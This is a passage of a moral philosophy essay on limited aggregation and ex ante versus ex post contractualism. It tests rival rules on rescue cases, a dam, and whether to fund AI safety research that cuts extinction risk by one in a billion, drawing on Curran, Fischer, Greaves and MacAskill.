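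On the ex ante view, Francis's view and Lazar's second hybrid, the simple answer to all three arguments is that we should snap our fingers in the second case too, because the victim is a random member of a huge group. This may be unwelcome, but it is consistent with pressing every button.

### The same conflict without risk

Wu shows that this answer is not enough, because the principles about choice over time conflict with limited aggregation even when every outcome is certain. In Wu's example, a rescuer must choose between two islands on each of three successive days. Suppose losing an arm counts as 60,000 on the unit scale and losing a finger as 5,000.

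| Day | First island | Second island | Whom limited aggregation favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives (2,000,000) | 40 arms (2,400,000) | Second island |
| Tuesday | 80 arms (4,800,000) | 1,600 fingers (8,000,000) | Second island |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers (irrelevant to a life) | 1 life (1,000,000) | Second island |

A rescuer who follows the rule each day saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. Choosing the other island each day would have saved twice as many of each. If the rescuer had to choose between the two sets of three islands at once, limited aggregation would favour the three the rescuer passed over. So if it is permissible to choose the outcome of any series of permissible choices, limited aggregation contradicts itself. This problem affects ex ante and ex post versions alike, since nothing here is uncertain.

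Horton had earlier argued that limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma." One horn is a related reversal, in which groups that lose separately win when combined. Hart denies that the dilemma is fatal.

Wu concludes that supporters of limited aggregation must reject all three principles, and argues that they have independent reasons to do so. The first principle conflicts with the idea that two goods can be so different that a small bonus doesn't settle the choice between them. Suppose you are permitted to choose tea over coffee plus a dollar, and on another day to choose coffee over tea plus a dollar. If you make both choices, you end up with a tea, a coffee and no money, when you could have had both drinks and two dollars. Nobody could sensibly choose the first outcome over the second in a single decision.

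The second principle conflicts with limits on what morality can demand. You may have to suffer one more second of great pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, however long you have already suffered. But morality cannot require you to suffer for decades to spare any number of people an hour each. (Wu builds the decades out of 20,000 such seconds, which come to only about five and a half hours. A longer series would make the point.)

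Wu argues against the third principle using a puzzle from Warren Quinn about a machine that gives electric shocks. Each turn of the dial makes a barely noticeable difference and pays $10,000, so it seems you should always take the next turn. But after 1,000 turns you would be in agony with $10 million, which is worse than no shocks and no money.

These examples show that the principles do not hold for every kind of choice. They are less conclusive about an impartial rescuer, who isn't choosing between drinks or sacrificing anything. The weakest principle is the hardest to dismiss. The case against it depends on cyclical preferences, which Wu acknowledges are far more controversial than limited aggregation itself.

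Wu's second argument is more general. Wu distinguishes two ways of deciding what to do. From the Immediate Perspective, a person considers the effects of the present choice, including its effects on later options. From the Planning Perspective, a person compares whole plans and follows one of the best. Horton's principles require both perspectives to apply to the same decision, since the present choice must match an identical one made in isolation, while the series must match its final outcome. The two perspectives agree under theories that rank outcomes without cycles, which may be why people assume that both always apply.

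A supporter of limited aggregation can take either perspective. On the Immediate Perspective, the rescuer saves the 40 arms on Monday because nothing she does that day affects anyone on the islands at stake later. Wu compares this to being able to improve David Attenborough's lunch next Sunday by snapping your fingers. If nothing you do before Sunday affects the lunch or your ability to improve it, the lunch gives you no reason to do anything on Monday. On the Planning Perspective, the rescuer saves the two lives on Monday as the first step in the better plan.

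Horton objects to both the Immediate Perspective and the Planning Perspective. Suppose that on Monday the rescuer could also save all three first islands or all three second islands at once. On the Immediate Perspective, the rescuer should choose the first islands if this option is available, but must otherwise save the second islands day by day. It seems absurd that bringing about an outcome at once could be wrong when the steps leading to it are required. Suppose instead that the rescuer has a weak heart and may die after Monday's choice. On the Planning Perspective, whether to save the lives or the arms depends on the rescuer's health, which seems equally absurd.

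Wu replies that each objection relies on the rival perspective, so neither should persuade us once we decide which perspective to adopt. This reply protects limited aggregation from contradiction, but both objections may still be sound, in which case limited aggregation has an unwelcome result whichever perspective we adopt. Full aggregation avoids this problem because its verdicts on the three days agree with its verdict on the combined choice.

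### Justifying each step when we take it

Frick assesses each step separately, at least where a plan unfolds over time. His decomposition test divides a course of action into successive steps, unlike his argument for the lottery vaccine, which divides one decision among a million children. A plan passes only if we can justify each step to each person when we take it. If one step fails, we cannot defend the plan by saying that it was a good bet for everyone at the start.

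The antidote case passes the test. Given what we know, bringing a patient the chancy antidote is in that patient's interest, and this is as true of the billionth patient as of the first. If we learned that the chancy antidote would fail for the next patient, we would have to bring that patient the reliable one.

A lottery that Dougherty takes from the philosopher James Lenman fails the test. A government draws lots, gives the winners a benefit and has the police kill the losers. If there are few enough losers, entering the lottery may be in everyone's interest beforehand. The government can justify the draw to each citizen on those grounds, but once it knows who has lost, it cannot justify killing them. The test therefore forbids the policy, although a simple ex ante view would permit it.

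In Lenman's second version, someone presses a button, and a machine holds the draw and kills the losers without further human action. The plan now has only one step, which comes before anyone has lost, so it passes the test. Dougherty's roulette wheel passes for the same reason. Yet being killed by a machine rather than by the police makes the losers no better off.

A defender could say that what matters is whether anyone ever acts against a known victim. But suppose an operator can see whom the machine has picked and has a minute to stop it. Letting it continue is a further step, which the operator cannot justify to the victim. If the designers leave out the stop button, the operator has no such step to justify. The defender could condemn the designers for leaving out a cheap safeguard, as Frick would condemn officials who refuse to pay for a cheap test. This reply works only where a safeguard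 was possible, and pressing Lenman's button seems wrong even where none was.

### Lazar's rules and the length of the series

In the example with 2,000 headaches, Lazar's ex post principle forbids any series of more than ten choices. Each choice adds 10 units of expected death, so after the eleventh the total is more than 100 times as great as any one headache, and the people with headaches lose their claims.

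Lazar suggests that a supporter of the ex post principle could treat acts and series differently. It might be permissible to begin a series because each risk in it is justified, but wrong to create the same overall danger through a single act. This would require a theory of how the permissibility of an act depends on the series it belongs to. Lazar thinks that sometimes the series justifies the act instead, and considers the approach unlikely to succeed.

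Both hybrids permit the series with 2,000 headaches at any length, but this isn't true of every series. Suppose each choice would cure only 50 headaches. In a single choice, we should still cure them, because they outweigh the risk by 50 units to 10 and there are claims on both sides. If we decide on 15 such choices at once, the people with headaches lose their claims, because the expected deaths weigh 150 units. The 15 people at risk keep theirs, because 750 headaches are not quite enough to remove a 10-unit claim, so we would have to prevent the risks. But if we decide on 21 choices at once, the 1,050 headaches remove the claims of the people at risk too, and we should cure the headaches.

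In the second hybrid, possible harms can also defeat claims that survive this test. That doesn't help here, because Lazar compares each headache with the combined claims of the people at risk. These weigh 150 units, enough to make a single headache irrelevant. Both hybrids therefore permit 10 of these choices, forbid 11 to 20 and permit 21 or more. A different cut-off would shift the forbidden range but not eliminate it. Lazar requires only that beginning a long series can sometimes be permissible. The hybrids still meet this requirement, but the length of the series affects whether they permit it.

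### One improvement or a million?

So far, each risk in a series has fallen on different people. When the same people are affected every time, even the rules that permit a series of any length can give different answers for an act and the programme it belongs to.

Suppose a dam protects a city of a million people, who would all die if it burst. Engineers could make a million small improvements, each of which would cut the chance of a burst by one in a billion. Together they would cut it by one in a thousand. The resources for each improvement could instead cure 2,000 headaches elsewhere, with different sufferers each time.

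| | One improvement | A million improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Each resident's claim | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Residents' claims in total | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Headaches in total | 2,000 | 2 billion |
| Full aggregation | Cure the headaches | Cure the headaches |
| Ex ante view | Cure the headaches | Improve the dam |
| Francis's view | Cure the headaches | Improve the dam |
| Lazar's second hybrid | Cure the headaches | Improve the dam |

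No resident has enough at stake in a single improvement to make a headache irrelevant. Over the whole programme, however, each resident has a claim of 1,000 units, which makes the two billion headaches irrelevant. The answer changes once the programme has more than 100,000 improvements. If the officials apply one of these three rules to each act separately, they will cure headaches a million times and leave every resident with a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. The same rule, applied to the whole programme, would have required them to remove that risk.

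The case for judging the programme as a whole is that the small risks add up within a single life. Each resident bears all million of the neglected risks, whereas the two billion headaches are spread across different people. A resident's complaint about a one-in-a-thousand risk of death combines only risks to herself, so the separateness of persons gives no reason to divide it into a million trivial complaints. Wu suggests that the Planning Perspective may apply to choices that repeatedly affect the same person, and the Immediate Perspective to those that affect each person once. Judging the programme as a whole also prevents officials from avoiding a strong claim by splitting one decision into many.

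But an engineer who can make only one improvement doesn't control the programme. If nobody will make the others, each resident gains only one billionth, and it would be odd to leave 2,000 headaches untreated for the sake of a programme that will never exist. If other people will make them anyway, the engineer still adds only one billionth. It is also unclear where a programme ends. The same residents depend on bridges, hospitals and food inspections, and if we combined every decision that affects their safety, we couldn't judge any of them without judging all the rest.

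One answer is to count the whole risk that each decision affects. A council that votes on the whole budget for the dam is deciding about a one-in-a-thousand risk, even if workers later carry out the plan in a million steps. This fits Walen's view that a policymaker who regulates an emergent problem performs an act of her own. The engineer deciding whether to make one improvement should count the one-in-a-billion reduction in each resident's risk, plus any effect on whether others will continue the work. If the first improvement would raise the chance of completing the programme by one in a thousand, that effect would cut each resident's risk by about one in a million, a thousand times as much as the improvement itself.

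This answer works when somebody decides about the programme as a whole, but a million engineers might each make one choice without influencing the others. Each could follow the rule correctly and cure 2,000 headaches. Every resident would then be left with the one-in-a-thousand risk, even though no engineer would have neglected a claim of more than 0.001 units.

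## Weighing a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk of extinction from AI

Each improvement to the dam would cut the risk of death by one in a billion for a million people. Suppose a grant for AI safety research would cut that risk by the same amount for everyone alive, by lowering the probability that AI causes human extinction during their lifetimes. The money could instead do good in other ways, and the rules differ on whether the grant can be weighed against those uses.

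About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If we count only them, the grant averts 8,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8.2 expected deaths. Each person's ex ante claim is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.001 units, or a thousandth of a headache. If people have 40 years left on average, which is about 1.26 billion seconds, the grant adds about 1.3 seconds to each person's expected life.

Suppose the grant money could instead save one known person from certain death, cure ten million people's headaches, or treat 5,000 children who each have a 1/1,000 risk of dying of an illness. The treatment would remove that risk, and the children's risks are independent of one another.

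| Option | Each person's claim | Total | Claim needed to count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 0.001 | 8.2 million | 0.00001 |
| One known death | 1,000,000 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Ten million headaches | 1 | 10 million | 0.01 |
| 5,000 children | 1,000 | 5 million | 10 |

### Which rules would fund the grant?

The next table gives each rule's choice and the figures that decide it. "Sufficiently outweighs" again means more than 100 times as large.

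| Rule | Against one known death | Against ten million headaches | Against 5,000 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Grant: 8.2 million to 1 million | Headaches: 10 million to 8.2 million | Grant: 8.2 million to 5 million |
| Ex ante view | Known person: 0.001 is below 10,000 | Headaches: 0.001 is below 0.01 | Children: 0.001 is below 10 |
| Worst-hit rule | Known person: 0.001 is below 10,000 | Headaches: 0.001 is below 0.01 | Children: 0.001 is below 9,930 |
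| State-by-state rule | Grant: 8.2 million to 1 million | Headaches: 10 million to 8.2 million | Grant: 8.2 million to 5 million |
| Lazar's ex post principle | Grant: 8.2 million to 1 million | Grant: headache sufferers have no claims | Grant: 8.2 million to 5 million |
| Lazar's first hybrid | Known person: nobody else has a claim | Headaches: no claims, so 10 million to 8.2 million | Grant: no claims, so 8.2 million to 5 million |
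| Lazar's second hybrid | Grant: 8.2 million defeats a claim of 1 million | Headaches: no claims, so 10 million to 8.2 million | Grant: no claims, so 8.2 million to 5 million |
| Francis's view | Grant: 8.2 million to 1 million | Headaches: 10 million to 8.2 million | Grant: 8.2 million to 5 million |
| Ceiling of 1,000 units | Grant: 8.2 million to 1 million | Grant: 8.2 million to just under 1,000 | Grant: 8.2 million to 5 million |

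The ex ante view and the worst-hit rule reject the grant in all three cases, and they would reject it even against a claim as weak as a single headache. A headache weighs 1 unit, so a competing claim needs at least 0.01 units to count, and nobody's claim to the grant exceeds 0.001. We would have to lower the cut-off from a hundredth to a thousandth before the grant counted against one headache, so this verdict doesn't depend on the exact cut-off.

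The worst-hit rule also fails here, even though it was supposed to take account of victims whom nobody can name yet. As with the toxic gas, the risk is correlated, so the worst-hit person and the eight-billionth have the same one-in-a-billion stake in the grant. According to Steuwer, the rule goes wrong because it considers only how bad the worst case is for one person, not how bad it is for everyone in it.

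The contrast is greater because the children's risks are independent. There is a 99.3% chance that at least one of the 5,000 would die without treatment, so the worst-hit child has a claim of about 993,000 units. A competing claim therefore needs 9,930 units to count, compared with 10 on the ex ante view. Although the rule is designed to help statistical victims, it makes the threshold for the grant to compete with the children about a thousand times higher.

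On Francis's view and Lazar's second hybrid, the grant counts against every rival. It loses to the headaches only because there are ten million of them, and it would win if there were eight million. Full aggregation yields the same verdicts, so neither rule gives 8.2 expected deaths any special priority over headaches.

Some of that is welcome. Lazar imagines many people who each have a 9/10 risk of a headache, competing only with one woman who has a one-in-a-billion risk of death. He thinks it would be very strange if none of the people facing headaches had a claim. The grant concerns 8.2 billion people with stakes like the woman's, and on both rules the larger number adds to the total without making any headache irrelevant.

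Lazar's ex post principle and the ceiling each give the grant priority over preventing any number of headaches. Anyone who thinks it wrong to put the headaches first here could accept either view, but both have the drawbacks already described.

The two hybrids differ only in the case of the known person. She stands to lose 1,000,000 units, and the relevant expected harm that the grant would avert is 8.2 times as great. Under the first hybrid, that is not enough to remove her claim, so the view implies that we should save her. It would imply funding the grant instead if the grant averted more than 100 expected deaths, which would require cutting the risk by just over 12 in a billion. Under the second hybrid, any larger total of relevant harm defeats her claim, so averting 8.2 expected deaths is enough to justify funding the grant.

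The table omits the approach that lets us ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes, because its answer depends on which outcomes we consider. Suppose the probability of extinction is about 5% with or without the grant. That is far too high to ignore, and a rule that puts safety first would fund the grant before curing any number of headaches. But we could instead consider the states in which the grant prevents extinction. Their combined probability is one in a billion, and if we ignore them, the grant achieves nothing.

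### Trivial compared with what?

Whether a claim of 0.001 units is relevant depends on the claim it competes with. On the ex ante view, it counts against any claim of up to 0.1 units, the weight of a one-in-ten-million risk of death. According to the figure Francis cites, that is roughly the chance of a fatal injury on a single car trip in the United States.

Suppose the only alternative to the grant is a road repair that would spare each of a million drivers a one-in-ten-million risk of death. Each driver has a claim of 0.1 units. The claims to the grant are just strong enough to count, and they total 8.2 million units, compared with 100,000 for the drivers. So a one-in-a-billion cut can take priority even on the ex ante view, provided that nobody on the other side has much more at stake.

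If the repair would spare each driver a two-in-ten-million risk of death, each driver's claim rises to 0.2 units, and the claims for the grant no longer count. On the ex ante view, the repair should then be chosen over the grant, even though the repair averts only 0.2 expected deaths and the grant averts 8.2.

The worst-hit rule rejects the grant even in the first version. The drivers' accidents are independent, so there is a 9.5% chance that at least one of them would die, and the worst-hit driver has a claim of about 95,000 units. If the danger were instead one bridge collapsing under all million drivers, the worst-hit driver's claim would be 0.1 units and the rule would favor the grant.

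These cases show that small chances can matter on the ex ante view, but this rarely helps the grant in practice, because almost any budget that could pay for it could cure somebody's headache instead.

### Ten patients or a hundred million citizens

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that work on catastrophic risk gives people very weak claims on both the ex ante and ex post readings. She is arguing against longtermism, the view that we have compelling reason to improve the prospects of people in the very far future because there may be so many of them.

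In her main example, a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all during their lifetimes. The research would halve that risk, averting 50 expected deaths, compared with ten for the treatment.

On the unit scale, each citizen has an ex ante claim of 0.5 units, and a claim must be at least 10,000 units to count against a patient's. Curran defends this result with a version of Voorhoeve's test. Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road. It would be wrong for him not to cross, even though there is a very small risk that a car will kill him. Curran argues that if Harry may not put his small risk of death before the child's large one, then a small risk of death is not relevant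 to a large one.

An ex post theorist might answer that 50 citizens will die if Arthur treats the patients. Curran replies that there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die, because the catastrophe would kill everyone or no one. If the citizens' risks were independent, Arthur could tell the patients that he expected to save 50 other people, and she accepts that an ex post theorist should then fund the research. As things are, he is almost certain that choosing the patients will cause no deaths. In her view, an expected number of deaths matters only to the extent that it reflects what we can reasonably expect to happen.

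Most of this argument carries over to people alive today. The 100 million citizens already exist, and Curran sets aside puzzles about people whose existence depends on what we do. Leaving out future generations doesn't weaken her case either. She cites Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's estimate that the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion, but on her account, claims too weak to count remain irrelevant however many there are.

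Curran traces the weakness of these claims to how little we can control the far future. This premise applies less well to a catastrophe in the next few decades, because some decisions made now might change its probability by a large amount. To the objection that many real risks are far higher than one in a million, she replies that the strength of a claim depends on how much we can reduce a risk, not on how high it was to begin with. This is correct on the ex ante view, but it makes her conclusion about the living depend on what safety work can achieve.

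Curran considers Kacper Kowalczyk's suggestion that we test claims for relevance before discounting them, so that the citizens' possible deaths would count against the patients' certain ones. She responds with the example of a new flight path over a remote island, which would shorten many flights but expose the island's only inhabitant to a tiny risk from a falling plane. If we test relevance first, the passengers' convenience is irrelevant to the islander's possible death, and we would never be permitted to open the route.

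That is a sound objection to a rule on which every possible death excludes lesser claims. It doesn't affect Francis's view, on which the islander's small risk can count against a certain death but can't exclude anyone else's convenience. Lazar's second hybrid also permits the flights. Under both rules, Arthur should fund the research, which outweighs the alternative by 50 million units to 10 million.

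Curran's remaining argument is that weighing such heavily discounted claims against the patients' claims would disrespect the patients. Francis's intuition about the Texans and New Yorkers supports the opposite view, and the disagreement is over whether it matters that the citizens' risks are correlated. A citizen's risk is the same whether the others would die with her or separately. Anyone who accepts the Individualist Restriction must therefore give her claim the same standing in both cases. An ex post theorist who follows Curran has to reject the restriction.

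Francis needs the restriction more here than in the case of Ted. Steuwer has suggested that it begs the question to describe saving Ted as leaving 800 people dead rather than as leaving eight million people with a small risk. Francis replies that both descriptions are accurate, and that it matters that 800 people will die. But we can't say that anyone will die if we turn down the grant, because the chance that nobody dies as a result is 999,999,999 in a billion.

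Curran doesn't conclude that we should neglect catastrophic risk. She notes that the same reasoning would count against much present-day work on natural disasters. She also thinks a plausible theory should tell us to stop a train before it kills an unconscious man on the track, however many passengers this delays, and should at least permit us to work on catastrophic risks. She suggests that there may be no theory that can consistently do both. That seems too pessimistic, since Francis's view and Lazar's second hybrid each do both. Their drawback is that they allow enough late passengers to outweigh the death of one person who has yet to be selected at random from a large population.

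### Bednets or extinction risk?

Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author make a similar case in Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a 2023 post for a research organisation that studies how to do the most good. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. The post adopts ex ante contractualism and leaves room for some aggregation. It has three steps:

1. When harms are certain, we should prevent a few grave ones before any number of comparatively tiny ones.
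2. The same is true of risks. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We should probably save Amy.
3. Bednets reduce some people's risk of death by much more than work on extinction risk reduces anyone's.

The second step depends heavily on how large a claim must be, relative to Amy's, to count. Amy has a claim of 500,000 units, and each of the others has a claim of 10,000. If the cut-off is a hundredth of Amy's claim, a claim needs only 5,000 units to count, so we should save the 200, whose claims total 2 million units. The post allows that 1,000 people with a 49% risk could come before one person with a 50% risk. The cut-off must then fall somewhere between a 1% and a 49% risk when compared with a 50% risk, and the post doesn't argue for a particular point in that range.

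The third step needs an estimate of how much safety work lowers the risk of extinction. Fischer and his co-author say people commonly assume that efforts to reduce this risk might lower it by one basis point, or 1/10,000. If that means the total probability falls by 1/10,000, everyone alive gains 100 units. Suppose a bednet cuts an especially vulnerable child's risk of death by 0.3%, a figure that one reader of the post used. The child's claim is then 3,000 units, and a competing claim needs 30 to count. The claims of everyone alive would count, and together they would easily outweigh the child's, because the reduction in risk would prevent 820,000 deaths in expectation.

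But the post later uses the phrase "multiplying through", which suggests that the work reduces whatever risk there is by one ten-thousandth. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the largest man-made risk other than AI at 1 in 30. A ten-thousandth of that is one in 300,000, or about 3.3 units for each person, so this reading changes the verdict to favor the bednets.

Fischer and his co-author concede that AI could be an exception. If the probability of extinction is high enough for people now alive, and if we can reduce it enough, then work on AI risk comes first even for a contractualist. In 2023 they doubted that most people's views about AI supported this, since estimates of the risk varied widely and many were quite low.

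Readers of Rethink Priorities' post replied that the argument would also justify implausible conclusions. One described a woman named Mary, who will die of a rare disease unless 330 million Americans each pay about $3 to cure her. The same money could buy 330 million bednets. If each net had a 0.3% chance of saving a life, the nets would save about 990,000 people. (The reader later noted that the average net is much less effective.) But each recipient would have at most 3,000 units at stake, and a claim must reach 10,000 units to count against Mary's. The reasoning that favors buying bednets over reducing extinction risk therefore also favors curing Mary over buying the bednets.

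Another reader proposed that deaths should be relevant to other deaths whatever their probability, so that enough small risks could outweigh Mary's certain death. Fischer said he would have suggested the same thing. The proposal restores the case for bednets, but it also restores the case for reducing extinction risk, because a one-in-a-billion chance of death is still a chance of death. The choice between bednets and AI safety would then depend on expected deaths, as it does on Francis's view. A contractualist who wants to support the bednets but not the grant has to find and defend a principle that separates them.

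Fischer's other suggestion is to compare only the options that a donor takes seriously, which would leave Mary out if no donor is considering her. This makes the post's conclusion more modest. One reader pointed out that the ex ante view might favour people in small communities over the global poor, because a donor can be fairly sure of helping a particular neighbour, while any one recipient of a bednet is unlikely to be saved by it.

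A further objection concerns research into whom to help. If we are certain to help A and then begin to consider B and C as well, A's chance of being helped may fall to one third. This loss of two thirds is larger than the one-third gain to B or to C, so the ex ante view would seem to forbid the research.

Several readers also raised the problem of statistical lives, which Fischer called "bad but not a dealbreaker". He treats ex ante contractualism as one of several theories that deserve some weight, so he mainly argues that a donor shouldn't put everything into reducing extinction risk. That is a reasonable use of a theory with known faults, but his argument gives no reason to think the theory is right about extinction, where following it means neglecting the largest number of deaths.

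### Where does a billionth come from?

The size of a cut is the total risk multiplied by the share of it that we remove. If the risk from AI is 10%, removing one part in 100 million of it cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Ord estimates the risk that an asteroid will cause extinction at one in a million, so we would have to remove a thousandth of that risk for the same cut.

Nobody can measure either factor for AI. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill make an assumption intended to be cautious, that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending on AI safety would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by at least 0.001%, or one in 100,000. If the reduction is proportional to spending, each $100,000 lowers the probability by one in a billion, and each expected death averted among people now alive costs about $12,000. The assumed reduction also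 covers catastrophes that humanity would survive in a permanently diminished state, so the cut in the risk of extinction alone might be smaller.

Experts disagree widely about the total risk. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned of a substantial risk of an AI takeover. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has warned that we may be unable to control systems more intelligent than ourselves. Neither warning is an estimate of the probability of extinction, since a takeover might not kill everyone. But if the danger could come within the next few decades, most people now alive would be exposed to it.

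A high total risk leaves more for a large decision to remove. The table shows what different cuts would mean for each person alive:

| Cut in the risk | Each person's claim | Gain in expected life | Expected deaths averted | Largest individual risk of death it counts against on the ex ante view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 1.3 seconds | 8.2 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3.5 hours | 82,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
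| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 35 hours | 820,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 146 days | 82 million | Certain death |

A law or treaty that lowered the risk by one percentage point would thus give each person a substantial claim. Even on the ex ante view, that claim would easily count against the headaches and the children. It would only just count against the known person's death, and it would not count if the cut-off were a fiftieth. An ex ante theorist who used that cut-off might have to save the one person rather than prevent 82 million expected deaths.

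A single donation falls far short of this. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumption, $1,000 cuts the risk by one in 100 billion, which gives each person 0.00001 units, or about a hundredth of a second. If the ex ante view applies to each donation separately, it implies that the money should go almost anywhere else.

The size of the budget also matters because safety spending benefits the same 8.2 billion people each time, so each person's claim grows as we spend more. Spending more on treatment reaches more children without strengthening any child's claim. Suppose $100,000 buys either the grant or the treatment of 5,000 children, and that the benefits of both grow in proportion to spending. With $2 billion, we could give everyone alive 20 units or treat 100 million children with claims of 1,000 units each. The 20 units are twice what is needed to count, and safety work is the better choice because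 it prevents 164,000 expected deaths, compared with 100,000 for treatment.

So on the ex ante view, a foundation with $2 billion should fund safety research, while 20,000 donors with $100,000 each should all treat children. The same difficulty about acts and programmes arose in the dam case. Under the worst-hit rule, either budget should go to treating children, because it is practically certain that at least one child will die, and a competing claim then needs almost 10,000 units.

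Whether the grant is justified can also depend on how we raise the money. If everyone alive paid an equal share of a $100,000 grant, each would owe about 0.0012 cents. Someone who earns $1 an hour earns almost 30 times as much in 1.3 seconds. If people value their remaining time at anything like that rate, the levy is in nearly everyone's ex ante interest, and the ex ante view supports it. On that view, the grant is unjustified only when the money could go to someone with a much stronger claim.

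### If the outcome is already settled

In all these figures, the billionth is a single probability. Steuwer elsewhere defends discounting claims by objective risk. On that view, we also have to ask how much of the billionth is objective chance and how much reflects our ignorance.

Suppose first that whether AI kills everyone depends on choices people have yet to make, and that the grant lowers the objective chance of extinction by one in a billion. Each person then has a claim of 0.001 units, and the view has the same implications as the ordinary ex ante view.

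Suppose instead that technical facts already settle the matter. For example, a training method now in use may have a hidden fatal flaw, which the grant is certain to reveal if it exists. If we think the chance of such a flaw is one in a billion, then either everyone alive has a claim of 1,000,000 units or no one has a claim. As with Anne, the trapped miner, we don't know whether there is a victim.

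We would have to fall back on credence and decide whether to discount the claims by it before or after testing them for relevance. If we discount first, each claim weighs 0.001 units and is too weak to count against the known person's death. If we test first, the claims do count, and they total 8.2 million units after discounting. But testing first is the state-by-state rule, which Steuwer rejects.

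Most real research probably lies between these cases, where the same one-in-a-billion cut in risk can give different results. Suppose we think there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the flaw exists, and that if it does, the grant has an objective chance of one in a million of averting the disaster. If the flaw is real, each person has a claim of 1 unit, which counts against a headache but not against a child's claim of 1,000 units. Now suppose instead that the flaw has a one-in-a-million chance of existing, and that if it does, the grant has a one-in-1,000 chance of averting the disaster. If the flaw is real, each person's claim is then 1,000 units, as strong as a child's.

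The expected number of deaths averted is 8.2 in both cases. A funder who followed the objective view would need to know how much of the one-in-a-billion reduction reflects chance and how much reflects ignorance. Even then, the funder would need a rule for acting on claims that may not exist.
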